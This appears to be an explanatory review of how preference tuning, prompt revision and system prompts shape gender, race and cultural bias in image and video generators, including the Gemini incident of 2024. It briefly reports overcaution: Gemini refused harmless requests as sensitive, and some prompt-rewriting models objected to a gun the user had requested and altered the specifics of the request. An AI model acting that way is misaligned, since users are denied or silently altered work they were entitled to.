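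The edited portraits probably overstate how much attractiveness matters in ordinary use. On pictures from five recent generators, the correlation between attractiveness and score was only 0.07 to 0.35. A simple correction of the scores for each face's predicted attractiveness reduced the correlation to between −0.01 and 0.11. OpenAI observed in 2023 that DALL-E 3 tends to draw people who match conventional ideals of beauty, but did not say whether preference training was the reason.

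### Preference tuning in video models

Optimizing for ImageReward turned many women into men, while fine-tuning with HPSv2.1 or PickScore made faces more female. A study of video shows the same dependence on the reward model. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one video model separately with three image reward models. They then requested videos of people doing 42 everyday things, such as baking or fishing, and had three vision-language models (language models that can also read images) label the people. Their gender score is

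(number of men − number of women) / total

A score of 0.8 means 90 percent of the people are men. The table gives the published scores as percentages. The prompts for the gender column named an ethnic group but no gender, and those for the last column named neither.

| Version of the video model | Men (%) | White people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 90 | 89 |
| Tuned with HPSv2.0 | 96 | 87 |
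| Tuned with HPSv2.1 | 61 | 93 |
| Tuned with PickScore | 69 | 88 |

Cai and colleagues describe their race score as a group's share minus one seventh, because they use seven groups. But some scores are lower than −1/7, which would mean a negative share. The scores are possible if the researchers instead subtracted one divided by the number of groups that actually appeared, so the last column of the table uses that rule. By this calculation, HPSv2.1 made the videos less diverse by race, although Cai and colleagues credit it with reducing the imbalance for White people.

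The changes in gender balance match the reward models' preferences. When Cai and colleagues had the models score still pictures, HPSv2.0 scored pictures of men 0.60 standard deviations higher than pictures of women, while HPSv2.1 and PickScore scored pictures of women about 0.1 higher. HPSv2.1's gap was barely larger than CLIP's, which was 0.07 in favor of women, yet tuning with HPSv2.1 cut the share of men by 29 percentage points. Training can amplify small differences in reward, as the formula for preference optimization predicts. HPSv2.1 may also have rewarded something that is more common in pictures of women, such as the attractive faces that Mannering and colleagues studied.

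To test this more directly, the researchers built one reward model to prefer men and another to prefer women, each using 2.94 million pairs of pictures. Tuning with the first produced 98 percent men, and tuning with the second produced 65 percent. This is good evidence that a slant in the ratings can change who appears in the output, although men remained the majority even when the reward model was built to prefer women.

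Results are harder to predict when developers combine several rewards. Developers tuned T2V-Turbo, a released video model, using HPSv2.1 and two other models as rewards. Men made up 92 percent of the people it generated, compared with 88 percent for the model it was built on.

### How prompt revision treats places

Reward models mostly influence images through training before release, while prompt revision happens each time someone asks for a picture. Prompt revision can be easier to study because some companies return the revised prompt to programmers. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) used this access to audit OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in January 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Imagen 4 in spring 2026.

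Their benchmark, WORLDVIEW, starts with 280 everyday requests in English, such as "a living room". The researchers added a place to each request and translated it into a language spoken there, for example "a living room in Italy" in Italian. With 31 pairs of place and language across 15 languages, plus the original requests, this makes 8,960 prompts. They calculated two scores from the revised versions:

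- *Contextual Markedness Score*: 1 minus the cosine similarity between the revised prompt with a place and the revised prompt without one. A high score means that naming the place changed the meaning of the revised prompt a lot.
- *Cultural Flattening Score*: the average of two shares. One is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of the place. The other is the share of prompts that contain at least one of the place's ten most distinctive added words.

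The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom. Finland had the highest, at up to 0.47. This suggests that the systems generate a roughly American living room when the prompt doesn't specify a country. Language may account for part of the gap, because the comparison prompt and the American prompts were both in English, while Finnish requests also had to be translated.

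Flattening was greatest for Switzerland and Finland, so its degree doesn't depend simply on whether a country is Western. In these places, the ten most distinctive words appeared in 77 to 96 percent of the revised prompts. The systems added "snow" and "birch" to Finnish requests even when the subject was advertising or politics. Egypt's distinctive words included "pyramid" and "sphinx", and Mexico's included "sombrero" and "mariachi".

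These scores measure text, so Urman and colleagues also tested whether the revision changes the images. They gave the original prompts and GPT-Image's revised ones to SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2, two open generators with no revision step, and had a vision-language model describe the images. With the revised prompts, the average flattening score of the descriptions rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 for FLUX.2. Kangaroos became distinctive of Australia and pubs became distinctive of the United Kingdom only with the revised prompts. India was a partial exception because the generators drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts too.

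At least for Australia and Britain, the generators did not make details such as pubs distinctive without the prompt revision. The main test covered only four English-speaking places, with a smaller study of Switzerland, and it didn't use the image models inside the commercial products. In those products, only 33 to 46 percent of the distinctive terms in the picture descriptions were already distinctive in the revised prompts, so much of the cultural content probably entered after the prompts were revised.

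### Instructions for the language model

The effect of prompt revision depends on what the developer tells the language model to do. In some newer open generators, a language model interprets the request, following a system prompt. It may pass its activations directly to the image generator without writing a new prompt, so users have no revised prompt to inspect.

In *Aligned but Stereotypical*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) tested eight generators on 1,024 prompts. The four that used a language model in this way depicted less varied people than the other four. The two groups also differ in other ways, such as training data, so the comparison can't show that the language model was the cause.

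To test the effect of system prompts more directly, the researchers changed only those prompts in two generators. The table gives the generators' bias scores for simple occupation prompts such as "a botanist". A score of 0 means an even mix across categories of gender, age, ethnicity and appearance.

| Instruction | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
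| Fixed instruction to be fair | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Fairness instruction written for each request | 0.804 | 0.746 |

Removing the default system prompt made little difference, so the prompt can explain only a small part of the imbalance. Park and colleagues attribute more of the imbalance to the prompt, because removing it also reduced the number of gendered words in text decoded from the language model's internal representation. However, most of that reduction evidently didn't carry over to the images.

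A fixed instruction to be fair made the imbalance slightly worse in both generators. Results were better when the language model first considered which stereotypes a particular request might trigger and then wrote an instruction to counter them, but the scores stayed far from zero.

Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, found larger effects by asking four language models to look for likely biases and write new prompts. For occupations, the share of people in Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures who weren't White rose from 25 percent to between 48 and 57 percent, and the share of women rose from 39 percent to between 44 and 49 percent. The overall share of women understates the change because increases in mostly male jobs were partly offset by decreases in mostly female ones. With the original prompts, 8 occupations had no women in any of their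 four pictures and 4 had no men, while with prompts written by Claude, every occupation had both.

Peinl's language models could write four different prompts for each request, so they could plan the set as a whole. A rewriter that handles one picture at a time can't balance a set; it would have to vary its choices at random, and in some cases it may make none. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, asked DALL-E 3 for "a successful person" 20 times. None of the revised prompts mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, and every picture appeared to show a young White man. When they asked for "a group of rich people", the rewriter added the word "diverse", and slightly fewer than half of the pictures showed some variety in skin tone.

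### Google's Gemini in February 2024

Google's Gemini chatbot began generating images of people in early February 2024. Within three weeks, users showed that it drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War, and Google suspended the feature. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave two reasons for the failures. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

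The first reason explains the soldiers, and the second explains why some users got no picture. Raghavan also said Google had wanted a request for football players to produce a range of people, but a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, to produce what it describes.

Raghavan did not say what the tuning consisted of, which model had become too cautious, or how often either failure occurred. Google could have fine-tuned the image generator, Imagen 2, instructed the chat model to add ethnic groups to users' requests, or done both. Prompt revision is a plausible cause of the historical errors. A generator trained only on web images would be unlikely to draw such soldiers, while a rule that adds ethnic groups to any request for people would easily produce them. Neither Google's account nor the images alone are enough to establish whether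 this happened.

OpenAI had made a similar change to DALL-E 2 on July 18, 2022, according to ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2*. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique "applied at the system level" to reflect the diversity of the world's population when a prompt such as "firefighter" specifies neither race nor gender. After the change, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not give the starting figure, so the increase could have been from 1 to 12 percent or from 5 to 60 percent.

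OpenAI did not explain that technique either. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes DALL-E 2 pictures that contained words the users had not requested. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, said that coherent text rarely appears in a picture unless it is in the prompt. The unrequested words would therefore fit a system that added text to prompts without showing it to the user.

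OpenAI disclosed more about DALL-E 3 in 2023, including that it had tuned ChatGPT's rewriting of prompts to describe more diverse people. It also reported that early versions sometimes wrongly added people to scenes or gave human traits to nonhuman things. In OpenAI's own test of how well the rewritten prompts met its guidelines, the system scored 60.8 before tuning and 64.0 after. Having a second language model rewrite the prompt again raised the score to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI initially released the version without this step, partly for speed.

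### Diversity and historical accuracy

A few months after the Gemini failure, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much asking for diversity reduces historical accuracy. They compiled 756 records of historical events and the people who took part, such as the Founding Fathers of the United States, and used Wikipedia to establish the participants' race or gender. They then asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to draw these people, with and without added wording about diversity.

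Software classified each face into one of seven racial groups. An image was correct about a group if it showed the group when it had taken part, or left it out when it hadn't. The table gives the results for DALL-E 3.

| Prompt | Groups right (%) | Extra groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| No added wording | 64.9 | 1.3 |
| Asks for diverse racial groups | 56.6 | 2.0 |
| Asks for diverse racial groups, with facts from Wikipedia | 68.6 | 1.0 |

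Asking for diversity lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points in DALL-E 3 and by 5 points in Stable Diffusion. Even without that request, DALL-E 3's pictures contained more racial groups than the events did. OpenAI's own prompt rewriting may have contributed, since it also applied to the plain prompts. Errors by the face classifier could add groups too, because a single mislabeled face in a crowd counts as an extra group.

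When a language model looked up facts about the participants and added them to the image prompt, the pictures were more accurate than they had been with no request for diversity. Much of the conflict between diversity and accuracy therefore comes from applying one rule to every request, and a rewriter that first checks who took part can avoid some of it.

Peinl's results suggest that newer language models often make this check unprompted. He tested a few requests like the ones that had embarrassed Google, such as a Viking and a king of England, and the models handled most of them correctly. But Mistral made three of its four kings of England women, and ChatGPT wrote a prompt for a female pope. Long, detailed prompts caused more trouble because the language models changed things the user had specified. For example, they objected to the gun in a request for a soldier with a gun.

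In the spring 2026 results, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 made an error related to Gemini's, adding a detail that fits some requests to others where it doesn't belong. Snow suits many Finnish street scenes but not every request about Finland, just as a range of ethnic groups suits a modern football team but not a German army unit in 1943. Urman and colleagues did not measure the race of historical figures, so their audit can't show whether these two systems repeat Gemini's specific mistake.

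### What a vague request should produce

When someone asks for "a firefighter", the system has to give the person a sex, an age and a skin color. Developers could let patterns in the training images determine these traits, match their proportions in some population, or vary them deliberately.

Relying on the training images involves the least intervention, but the results aren't neutral. As the research on captions and filters showed, the images that match a short prompt depend on what people choose to mention in captions and what the developer removed. Preference tuning also shifts a generator's output away from its training images and toward whatever its reward model scores highly.

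Peinl defines bias as an unfair departure from population statistics, and criticizes other researchers for assuming that an even split is always desirable. In Germany, women make up about 11 percent of volunteer firefighters and under 3 percent of professional ones, so one woman in a set of four pictures would overrepresent them. Baum and Villasenor similarly argue that street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should reflect the people who live there.

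This standard works well when the user specifies a place or time, but a request for "a firefighter" includes neither. OpenAI's 2022 aim of reflecting the world's population would, if taken literally, make more than half of the people in generated images Asian, wherever the user lived. Reliable figures also don't exist for many groups and roles. Even where they do, matching them can be a bad idea, because a generator that followed crime statistics, for example, would keep linking certain groups with crime, whatever the picture was for.

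Deliberate variety avoids the need to find the right statistic. It also gives users a choice between pictures, and Peinl found the varied sets were often more interesting to look at. But someone still has to decide which traits to vary and how much. Park and colleagues use an equal mix of seven ethnic groups as their reference, which matches no actual country, and they call the right distribution an open question. OpenAI likewise concedes that DALL-E 3's default may not match the makeup of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region".

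The case for variety is strongest when a request doesn't specify what a person looks like and the user will see several pictures. If the request refers to a real event or place, the pictures should match the facts, so the case for variety is weak. Google said it intended Gemini to make roughly this distinction, but the system failed to do so.

No default will suit everyone, so it helps if users can see the revised prompt and change it. But Urman and colleagues note that the ordinary web versions of these image generators typically don't show revised prompts. They also had to leave xAI's image generator out of their audit because the company had withdrawn access to its revised prompts.
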